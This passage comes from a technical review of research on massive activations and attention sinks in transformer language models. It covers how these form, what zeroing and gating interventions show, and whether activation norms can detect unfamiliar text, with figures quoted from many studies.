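| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | no |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | 742 | yes |
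| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | no |

The fourth model that failed was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with a peak of 132. The low peaks in the Qwen3.5 family are a real change from Qwen3. The exact count of 20 is doubtful because it includes Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B, whose listed ratios are below 1,000.

Whether a model counts as having massive activations also depends on which median is used. Sun and colleagues took the median over the whole hidden state, while Chen and colleagues used only the token with the peak. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that token has a median of 13.9, but the paper lists a cut-off of only 1.37 for the largest 10% of activations. The median over all tokens must be lower than that, so the original definition would probably count this model as having massive activations too.

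Within a model family, larger models usually have higher peaks, but peaks vary much more between families. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, had lower peaks. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 1,512, compared with 35,328 for the similarly sized Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues had only two such pairs and could not rule out other differences in training as the cause.

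Longer training has no consistent effect on the peak. In the Ling-mini family, it rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training of their own 7-billion-parameter model from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the peak fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, although the earlier OLMo-7B had them. In Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, massive activations appeared only when the text began with the special marker that opens inputs during training, so a test without this marker can miss them. Sun and colleagues left the marker out of their main experiments, though adding it did not move the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B.

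The pattern of token types also has exceptions. Owen and colleagues found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models. These words carry clear meaning, so the idea that models store constants only at tokens with little meaning to lose does not hold for every model.

### Models that do well without them

Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing test on many more models, again at the layer where massive activations first appear. The table gives WikiText perplexities.

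| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the values to their means made little or no difference in any of these models. This is evidence that massive activations are nearly constant in models well beyond LLaMA2, although the claim that models cannot work without them does not generalize as widely.

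Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would perform worse when their massive activations were zeroed. The damage tended to be worse where massive activations rose within a few layers and then stayed level, as in LLaMA2-7B. The test may partly explain this pattern. If a model builds up its massive activations over many layers, zeroing them where they first cross the threshold removes only the early part, and later layers may add the rest. So a model may still need its massive activations even if zeroing them this way does no harm.

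The result also depends on where in a layer the change occurs. In the LLaMA and Qwen models that Raman and colleagues tested, zeroing the extreme values in the feed-forward block's output ruined performance, but zeroing them one step earlier, before the block's last weight matrix, did little damage. In LLaMA2-13B, the earlier intervention raised perplexity only from 4.355 to 4.371. Raman and colleagues report that it also eliminated the massive activations in later layers, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Sun and colleagues saw when they zeroed them in LLaMA2-13B's hidden state.

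Training a model without massive activations avoids this problem, because the weights can adapt to their absence. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they normalised their vectors. In the usual pre-norm design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. In an alternative that normalises each block's output and the queries and keys in attention, the largest activation was 92 and the perplexity was 10.0. A finished model can therefore depend on massive activations even though good language modelling doesn't require them.

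A change to attention can have a similar effect. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the output of each attention head by a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, while using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads improved it only to 5.95. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares the largest activations in two much smaller models, with and without a gate. In Pythia-410M, the largest value in each layer, averaged across layers, rose to 320 during training without the gate and never exceeded 69.4 with it. In Qwen-1B, the maximum was 17,536 without the gate, at the first token, and 378 with it.

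## How massive activations form and how they relate to attention sinks

In the early layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from Alibaba, the first token's activations are about as large as those of other tokens. At layer 7, the first token's largest activations grow by a factor of several hundred. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found this jump at the same layer for quiz questions, mathematics problems and open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

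### Inside the layer

The jump begins at the RMSNorm step before the feed-forward block. RMSNorm first divides each token's vector by its root mean square, which gives the vectors similar lengths. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can make the lengths differ again. With weights of 3 and 0.5, for example, (1.4, 0.1) becomes (4.2, 0.05), while (0.1, 1.4) becomes (0.3, 0.7). At layer 7, the first token's vector lies mostly along coordinates with large weights, so it comes out of RMSNorm much longer than the others.

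The feed-forward block then amplifies this difference into a massive activation, which the residual stream carries onward. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, the middle layers added amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activation, so it stayed almost unchanged.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* tested the roles of RMSNorm and the feed-forward block by removing each in turn. Without RMSNorm, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. When the feed-forward block was removed, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Other parts of the model can therefore produce large values, at least temporarily, which weakens the claim that a single layer explains everything.

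The jump occurs at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper lists layer 6, but Mao and colleagues found the jump in the second layer of a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning rarely moves massive activations, so the layers may differ because the two methods detect different steps of a longer rise.

### A single coordinate as the switch

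Mao and colleagues looked for the trigger in LLaMA-3.2-1B, using sequences of five random tokens. They examined the vectors that enter the second layer's feed-forward block after RMSNorm. In one sequence, the first token's vector had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and absolute values below 2 in every other coordinate. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in coordinate 894.

They then replaced the input with random numbers. The block's output contained massive activations when they moved the largest number into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into other coordinates. Random numbers carry no meaning, so the response must come from the block's weights.

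LLaMA models use a gated feed-forward block, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together after passing one through a function called SiLU:

output = Σⱼ SiLU(gate sumⱼ) × (second sumⱼ) × dⱼ.

Here dⱼ is the column of the block's last weight matrix for unit j, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It maps 8 to 7.997 and −8 to −0.003.

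Suppose one input coordinate has the value t and the others stay fixed. If unit j weights that coordinate by gⱼ in the gate sum and by uⱼ in the second sum, the sums are gⱼt + bⱼ and uⱼt + cⱼ, where bⱼ and cⱼ come from the other coordinates. As t grows, these constants stop mattering. SiLU then returns about gⱼt if gⱼ is positive and about zero if gⱼ is negative, so

output ≈ t² × Σⱼ gⱼuⱼdⱼ, summed over the units with gⱼ > 0.

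The sum does not depend on t, so it is a fixed mix of columns, and doubling t quadruples the output. For a single unit with g = 1, u = 2 and the column (0, 5, 0), the output's middle coordinate is about 640 at t = 8 and 2,560 at t = 16. The rule is only approximate for small t, where SiLU is still curved, so going from t = 1 to t = 2 raises that coordinate from 7.3 to 35.2, a factor of 4.8.

Squaring makes the output large, but only a few coordinates become massive because one to three columns dominate the mix. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column accounts for more than 99.9% of the mix, measured by squared coefficients, and has very large entries in just a few coordinates. In the five other models that Mao and colleagues tested, two or three columns of similar shape dominate. The weights therefore already contain the pattern of a massive activation, and the input coordinate mainly sets its size.

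In three of the six models, the coordinate has to be strongly negative rather than positive. This is consistent with the derivation, because a large negative t activates the units with negative gⱼ, which produces a different mix.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues had earlier derived a squared response too, but to a direction in the input rather than a single coordinate. They assumed that SiLU barely changes its input for these tokens, which would make the output the same for an input and its exact opposite. But setting coordinate 894 to −25 removed the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Mao and colleagues compared the values before and after SiLU and found a cosine similarity of 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B, the model on which Sun, Canziani and colleagues based their assumption, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The earlier derivation seems to fit LLaMA2-7B but not models in general.

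Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose a reason why the first token nearly always triggers the response. It can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear transformation to it whatever text follows. They argue that these transformations move almost any token towards the trigger. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so much the same happens to them.

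Gated blocks produce massive activations efficiently, but models can also produce them without gating. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with gated blocks and 3,369 with ordinary two-layer blocks. It was still 688 when each block was a single linear layer and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks. In the last two designs, the values built up gradually over many layers.

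### When they appear in training

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked how massive activations form during training, partly in Pythia, a family of models with publicly released checkpoints. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates with the largest values at the end of training were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinate in common. Which coordinates become largest evidently depends on chance and is settled early in training.

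The leading coordinates took much longer to become clearly larger than the rest. With values ranked by size, the largest ratio between neighbouring values rose from close to 1 early in training to about 17 by the end.

An earlier study by the same group, from 2025, fitted a curve to the ratio between the largest and the median activation in 188 layers of Pythia models:

ratio = A e^(−λx) ln x + K, where x = γ × (training step) + t₀.

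With positive A and λ, the ratio rises quickly, peaks where x ln x = 1/λ and then declines. If λ is 0.1, the peak comes at x ≈ 5.7. The curve accounted for 98.4% of the variation on average, and the group predicted its five parameters from features of each model's architecture. A close fit with five adjustable parameters per layer describes the growth but does not explain it. The ratio can also rise while the massive activation shrinks, if the median falls faster.

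Experiments that change the architecture give clearer evidence that it affects massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues increased the size of each attention head from 8 to 128 coordinates, the largest activation grew from 291 to 3,818. These models also differed in total attention capacity, but the largest activation still grew when that capacity was held fixed. It rose from 1,205 with 512 heads of size 8 to 3,818 with 32 heads of size 128.

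Weight decay determines much of the rise and fall. When McClendon and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, the median activation kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. Across runs with different amounts of weight decay, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√(weight decay), so quadrupling weight decay would roughly halve the peak.

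Consistent with this, turning off weight decay in the 7-billion-parameter models raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. The balance between growth and decay may also explain why longer training enlarges massive activations in some models and shrinks them in others, since the effect would depend on whether a model's massive activations have already peaked.

The gradients on the weights that write to these coordinates were far too small to offset weight decay by themselves. But the Adam optimiser divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so a small but persistent gradient can still produce a substantial step. McClendon and colleagues found that after this rescaling, the updates were strong enough to keep these coordinates large.

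### Interventions in finished models

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that massive activations cause the sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector hardly changes direction between inputs after layer 7, so its key is also nearly constant and later tokens can attend to it in any text.

To test this, the paper zeroed the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm weights in the first token's vector before attention. The sinks weakened but did not disappear. With 10% of the coordinates zeroed, average accuracy over five tests rose slightly, from 64.4% to 64.9%. Zeroing the coordinates with the largest activations instead reduced accuracy on PIQA, a test with two choices per question, from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing.

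A sink is already visible in layer 7's attention, which runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. This counts against the paper's conclusion, because that part of the sink must have another cause. The paper attributes it to a rigid direction already present in the residual stream.

Mao and colleagues made a narrower change, altering only coordinate 894 of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was normally 0.89 and stayed there for coordinate values down to −2.5, but it dropped to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below.

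The drop supports a causal link, but the flat stretch is puzzling because it includes zero, where the t² term vanishes. Either the rest of the vector can still trigger a massive activation, or the sink can persist without one. The remaining 0.46 is also hard to interpret because the average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1. If attention were spread evenly across a ten-token text, the measure would still be 0.29.

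Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixed the three coordinates with massive activations at zero or at their median in every layer of three models.

| Model | Attention to the first token, before | Attention to the first token, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% |

The sink nearly vanished in Llama-3-8B but survived in the other two models, although the change severely damaged the predictions of all three. Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. The models differ in many other ways, and the test used only eight sequences. Even so, the result is strong evidence that massive activations sustain the sinks in Llama-3-8B but not in every model.

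### Training a model with one but not the other

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether sinks need massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
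|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with attention's input norm applied only to queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Training loss only on tokens 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one huge value can't shrink all the others as it does in RMSNorm. The model trained with DynamicTanh had the highest sink ratio in the table and almost no massive activations. The model still used the first token as its sink, but must have distinguished that token in some other way.

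From these results, Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and attention sinks are separable, and that they occur together because of the pre-norm design. Pre-norm lets values grow without limit in the residual stream, and the normalisation before each block turns a token dominated by such values into a nearly constant vector. A model can easily use that vector to form a sink, but a model without it can learn a sink in other ways.

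The evidence for sinks without massive activations is strong, but the evidence for massive activations without sinks is weaker because it comes mainly from the run with the loss restricted to late tokens. That model never learned to predict tokens near the start of a text, yet the sink ratio is measured over only the first 64 tokens. The model may have had more sinks at the lengths it was trained on.

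These results do not contradict Li's finding in Llama-3-8B, because a model trained with massive activations can depend on them for its attention sinks even if another model learns sinks without them.

### Sinks as a cause of massive activations

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, reverse the direction of cause. During training, each token sends a gradient back to the tokens it attended to, in proportion to the attention it gave them. For a token s, the gradient with respect to its value vector is

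Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ,

where aₜₛ is the attention that token t gives to token s and gₜ is the gradient at token t's attention output. Suppose 200 later tokens each give the first token 60% of their attention, and their gradients share a component of size 1. That component adds up to 120 at the first token. An ordinary token that receives 1% from each of them gets only 2.

Because RMSNorm removes a vector's length, this gradient shrinks roughly as 1/(root mean square of the vector) when it passes back through the norm, much as gradients of the cosine loss shrink for long embeddings. Chen, Lin and Yao argue that training responds to the concentrated gradients by making the first token's vector very long.

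In both their own models and released ones, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. They then trained models with V-scale, a change to attention that weakens the gradients passing back through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. A control that changed the gradients but not the forward computation had the same effect. This control makes the experiment particularly informative, because most other interventions change both what the model computes and how it learns.

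McClendon and colleagues, however, removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the vector's root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%. The length of the whole vector therefore controls the gradient, and the massive activation is one of several contributors to that length. This distinction matters much less in a model such as LLaMA2-7B, where two coordinates supply almost all of the length.

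### Limiting how tokens mix

Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers can make the tokens' vectors increasingly alike. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations together prevent this. Sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, since attention given to the first token is not available for the others. Massive activations reduce mixing between the sink token and the rest. This is probably because they make the sink token pass on nearly the same content in every text.

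The paper's main test removed the sink token's value vector, and sinks then returned even without any massive activations. Attending to a token with no value vector adds nothing, so it can't cause mixing. The result suggests that a sink requires a token that is harmless to attend to, and that a massive activation is only one way to provide one. The models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained also fit this explanation, because they kept their sinks after changes to normalisation.

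In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026) place the same idea in a larger account of how models process text. They propose that tokens mix broadly in the early layers, mix little in the middle layers and are selectively refined in the late ones. In their account, massive activations control both the reduced mixing and the compressed representations of the middle layers. Massive activations are present in layers consistent with this account.

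### Active and dormant heads

In 2024, Guo and colleagues introduced a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy that shows why an attention head might need a harmless token to attend to. In most positions, the next token depends only on the current one, so the model doesn't need attention. After certain trigger tokens, however, the next token is a copy of the one before the trigger. For example, if T is a trigger, "b T" continues with "b".

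A head that learns this task is active at triggers, where it attends to the token it has to copy, and dormant elsewhere. Softmax still forces the dormant head's attention weights to add up to 1, so it attends to the first token, whose value vector training has made very small. The two tendencies reinforce each other. More attention to the first token makes it more useful to shrink that token's value vector, and a smaller vector makes the first token safer to attend to because it adds less to the head's output.

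*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) summarises two changes to this toy model. Replacing softmax with ReLU removed the sink, since the attention weights could then all be zero. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam removed the massive activations but left the sink. This second result agrees with McClendon and colleagues' later finding that Adam helps maintain large coordinates, and it is further evidence that massive activations and attention sinks are separable.

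Real models have heads that behave similarly. Li found heads in GPT-2 that gave 79% to 97% of their attention to the first token in ordinary text but became active when the input contained a repeated sequence to copy.

However, not every sink belongs to a dormant head. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with a value vector near zero, which suppress a head's update, from sinks with a substantial value vector, which add the same content to many tokens. Both kinds look the same in a map of attention weights. The paper tested this distinction in vision transformers, but it may also help explain why the sink adds almost nothing in the toy task, while attention to tokens with massive activations adds a constant bias in LLaMA2-7B.

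### Attention without sinks

If sinks arise because attention weights have to add up to 1, removing that requirement should remove them. Sigmoid attention converts each score z separately into a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When 20 tokens each have a score of −4, softmax gives each a weight of 0.05, while sigmoid gives each 0.018, for a total of 0.36. Lower scores would bring the sigmoid total close to zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters trained with unnormalised sigmoid attention.

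Gated attention keeps softmax but lets a head switch off without a sink. Qiu and colleagues found that a gate on each head's output eliminated sinks in models with one billion and 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. When they placed the gate on the value vectors instead, massive activations disappeared but sinks persisted. This is probably because a gate on a value vector depends on the token supplying the content, so it can't switch a head off for one receiving token and leave it on for another.

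Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the gate also has to respond to the current context.

| Gate on the attention output | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per head, computed from the current hidden state | 6.4% | 186 |
| One per token, computed from the current hidden state | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per head, fixed after training | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Computed from the token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 |

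A gate shared by all heads can't switch off one head while leaving another on, which may be why it removed fewer sinks. The fixed and position-based gates can't adapt to the text, and they lowered the sink ratio only slightly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models use sinks as improvised gates and no longer need them when the architecture includes a gate that adapts to the text.

The gating results do not show whether massive activations disappear because the sinks do. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* points out that a gate also scales down the gradients that flow back from later tokens to the first token. In Pythia-410M, gating reduced attention concentration, gradient build-up and massive activations together. Chen, Lin and Yao's account predicts this, but the result would also fit an account in which a constant vector is less useful to the gated model.

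Gates seem to work best when a model has them from the start of training. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* added gated attention to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, and the model scored 49.5% on the MMLU exam, compared with 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the new gates disrupt what the model has already learned.

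## What activation size says about unfamiliar text

No published study appears to have shown that familiar text causes the massive activations in language models, or that smaller ones indicate unfamiliar text, and none appears to have tested either idea directly. Both are inferences from the behavior of image classifiers, which tend to give familiar inputs longer activation vectors.

Massive activations are nearly constant across inputs, as Raman and colleagues also observed, which counts against using them to detect unfamiliar text. A detector might still work if the small variation that remains depended on how familiar the text was.

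Massive activations at the first token can't depend on the rest of the text, because that token can attend only to itself. A news report and a string of nonsense that both begin with "The" have identical massive activations at that token. If every text starts with the same special marker, the values there are always the same. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token, so in these models their size gives no information about the text after that token. Only massive activations at later tokens, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B, could depend on more of the text.

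### One large value hides the others

A detector could use the norm of a token's whole vector instead, but when the vector contains a massive activation, the other values barely affect the norm. Suppose a vector has one value of 1,000 and 4,095 values of 1. Its l2 norm is √(1,000² + 4,095), or about 1,002.0. If an unfamiliar text halved all the small values, the norm would fall by only 0.15%, to about 1,000.5. Without the large value, the same halving would reduce the norm from 64 to 32. Raising the large value by 1% would change the norm more than halving all the small values would.

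The l1 norm is less vulnerable because it does not square the values. In the same example, it falls by 40%, from 5,095 to 3,047.5.

Averaging norms over a text creates another problem, because the average depends on the text's length. The first token's norm in LLaMA2-7B is about 2,968. If every other activation were about 0.2, the median that Sun and colleagues measured, an ordinary token would have a norm of about 12.8. The average norm would then be 308 for a text of ten tokens and 42 for a text of 100, even though ordinary tokens had the same norm in both. A detector that flags small averages would therefore tend to flag long texts. Leaving out the tokens with massive activations avoids both problems, but the detector then relies entirely on ordinary activations.

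### Normalisation cancels overall length

If an unfamiliar text halved every value in a vector, including the massive one, the norm would also halve, but RMSNorm would cancel the change, so the next block would receive the same input. Transformers usually normalise the last hidden state before computing the logits, so halving that state would leave the model's predictions unchanged too.

The cross-entropy argument for longer familiar vectors therefore does not carry over, since lengthening a transformer's last hidden state can't lower the loss.

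The length of an activation vector could still indicate whether text is unfamiliar, as it did for images in the networks that Haas and colleagues trained with normalisation. A detector can measure the residual stream before normalisation, where a vector's length affects how much each block can change its direction.

The answer also depends on which vector a detector measures. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but its keys and values have much smaller norms, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The first token attracts attention despite its key's small norm because the key and other tokens' queries point in nearly the same direction.

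### Random and repeated tokens

Nonsense text can indirectly test whether activation size is a sign of unfamiliar input, because sequences of random or endlessly repeated tokens are rare in training text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compared natural text with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and with a single random token repeated throughout. The table shows the share of attention heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

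| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most attention sinks remain when the input is random tokens, although Mistral-7B loses more than a fifth of them. The sink measure was also much the same across 17 types of natural text in the Pile, a large training collection. These figures measure attention, not the size of massive activations. But Mao and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2-1B random tokens, and massive activations still formed at the first one.

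Repeating a single token throughout the input eliminates the attention sink in three of the models. When all the tokens are the same, attention can only average identical vectors, so every token gets the same result as the first. All the tokens then develop massive activations, and attention spreads out among them. GPT-2 is an exception because it adds a different position vector to each token's embedding, so the copies are not identical. In the other three models, this very unusual input produces more massive activations than ordinary text does, not fewer as one might expect.

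The same thing happens when the repetition follows ordinary text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, studied why models asked to repeat a word many times eventually produce unrelated text. In LLaMA2, the norm of the repeated word's vector grew with the number of repetitions until it was close to the norm of the start-of-text marker's vector.

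Yona and colleagues traced this growth to the way the model detects the first token. The first attention layer's output for the first token depends on that token alone, whereas its output for a later token is normally a mixture that includes earlier tokens. If five other tokens come before the repeated word and attention is spread evenly, copies of the word make up half of the mixture after five repetitions and 99% after 500. They prove that as the repetitions increase, the output approaches the output for the word on its own, so later layers receive copies that resemble first tokens.

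A few neurons that add large values to the first token also add them to repeated tokens. When Yona and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the norms of both the first token and the repeated ones fell sharply. They found similar mechanisms in LLaMA1, LLaMA3 and Mistral. The large norms therefore come from an error about position, and a detector that flags small norms as unfamiliar would classify the repeated words as highly familiar.

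### Size and direction in ordinary text

Activation values that are large but not massive can vary with the text. In GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, values in the tails of the distribution help to identify a sentence's subject and style, even without information about which coordinate each value comes from. Japanese text is especially easy to recognise. The method needs labelled examples of every category and almost completely fails in two smaller Pythia models. It classifies text but does not test whether unfamiliar text has larger or smaller values.

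Averaging hidden states can remove much of the variation in their norms. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which tries to distinguish human writing from machine-generated text, pooled hidden states from the last eight layers and the final 20% of tokens. The pooled vectors had very similar l2 norms within each of GPT-J-6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the paper treats meaning as lying mainly in a vector's direction. Such a narrow range makes it harder to separate inputs by norm, though the norm could still be a useful score because AUROC depends only on how inputs rank.

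Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the l2 norm of activations in late layers tracks how intensively a model is reasoning. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set. They then had models answer exam questions with and without written-out reasoning, and selected the features whose activation rose most when the reasoning was written out.

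In the Qwen3 models, both these features and the l2 norm stayed fairly low until the last quarter of the layers and then rose sharply. Across layers, the rank correlation between them was 0.84 to 0.88 in four models. This is limited evidence of a link, because any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers, and the residual stream often grows with depth for other reasons. A comparison within one layer is more informative. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm was consistently higher when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

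The theory behind the claim is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. If the part of a hidden state that represents the text's meaning has length 3, and reasoning adds a perpendicular part of length 4, the hidden state's length rises from 3 to 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the increase in squared length sets upper and lower limits on the total increase in the reasoning features.

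The argument assumes that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues report on their conference poster that the cosine similarity between directions was below 0.02 in every layer. Even overlaps this small can add up. If 100 features each have activation 1, their squares sum to 100, but if every pair of directions had a cosine similarity of +0.02, the overlaps would add another 198 to the squared length. Overlaps of opposite sign would partly cancel, so the real error may be much smaller. The argument also isn't specific to reasoning, because adding any perpendicular component lengthens a vector.

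Zhang and colleagues then shrank hidden states to a tenth of their norm in the last quarter of the layers. In Qwen3-14B, shrinking the states with the largest norms damaged performance far more than shrinking the same share of states chosen at random. The tokens with large norms evidently matter for the answers, but their norms may not be the reason. Shrinking an important token's state could do more harm than shrinking an unimportant token's state even if both had the same norm.

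Zhang and colleagues try to explain the pattern with the cross-entropy argument from image classifiers. They propose that tokens critical to a correct continuation need more sharply separated logits and therefore longer vectors. The final normalisation weakens this argument. The effect also differs in direction, since classifiers tend to give long vectors to images they recognise with confidence, whereas the norm in these language models rose with output entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain. The correlation between norm and entropy was 0.52 to 0.67 over the last quarter of the layers.

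On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found larger norms for difficult mathematics and science exams than for the more general MMLU-Pro, but they did not test unfamiliar text. Their figures are also totals for whole sequences, so they depend on length. An answer of 2,000 tokens with an average norm of 60 has a larger total than an answer of 1,000 tokens with an average norm of 100. Harder questions usually lead to longer answers, so length could account for much of the difference. Their method of picking the best of several answers also adds up norms over all tokens, so it can favour longer answers.

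Kang and colleagues' experiment with DistilBERT also leaves the question open, because it measured the model's predictions on shifted reviews, not its activation norms.

### More concentrated activations for harder questions

The closest evidence on familiarity is about how evenly a vector's length is spread over its coordinates. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured the share of a hidden state's squared length that comes from its largest coordinates. If a vector has one value of 5 and nine values of 1, the largest tenth of its coordinates (the single 5) supplies 25/34, or 74%, of the squared length. Doubling the whole vector leaves this share unchanged, so the measure doesn't depend on the norm.

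In experiments mainly on Qwen2.5 models, the final token's activation vector in the last layer became more concentrated as mathematics problems got harder, as multiple-choice questions gained more wrong options, and as contexts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. It also became more concentrated when a passage contradicted what the model had learned.

The pattern is clear across whole data sets but noisy for single inputs. On a sample of 10,000 mathematics problems, the p-values were below 10⁻¹¹⁹, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 would be enough to produce such a value. A detector has to judge one input at a time, and with a correlation that weak, it would put many inputs in the wrong order.

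Hard problems can also be familiar, since a model may have seen many of them during training. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on invented facts and rules. The table gives results for the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, after 2,500 training steps.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Share of squared length in the top 5% of coordinates |
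|---|---|---|
| Facts from training | 81% | 29.60% |
| New facts that follow from familiar rule combinations | 63% | 29.75% |
| Facts that require unfamiliar rule combinations | 38% | 30.11% |

Concentration rose as inputs became less familiar, but only by about half a percentage point. Smaller models showed no consistent order. During a longer training run, the share for a fixed set of training examples rose from about 27.5% to 31.8%, then fell to 27.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model first relies on a few strong features and later spreads familiar inputs over many.

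This resembles the pattern in ReAct, where a few units dominate the vectors of some unfamiliar images. It also conflicts with the idea that extreme values are a sign of familiarity. But massive activations mostly occur at the first token and in the middle layers, far from the vectors that Jin and colleagues measured, so the finding does not concern them directly.

### Text length and backward rankings

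A score that separates two groups of text may be measuring something other than familiarity. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several detectors on Qwen3-0.6B. Each test used normal texts as the reference and treated texts with a particular label, such as spam or hate speech, as out-of-distribution (OOD). These texts are unusual relative to the reference, but the model's training data may well have included similar ones.

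One detector, Input-D²H, had an AUROC of 0.919 for detecting spam, but the spam messages were on average more than twice as long as the normal ones. When Saghir sorted the texts into bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of normal and spam messages from each bin, the AUROC fell to 0.530, barely better than guessing. The table compares Input-D²H with Saghir's own score, the trajectory radius.

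| OOD texts | Average length relative to normal texts | Input-D²H, all texts | Input-D²H, similar lengths | Trajectory radius, all texts | Trajectory radius, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 2.29 | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
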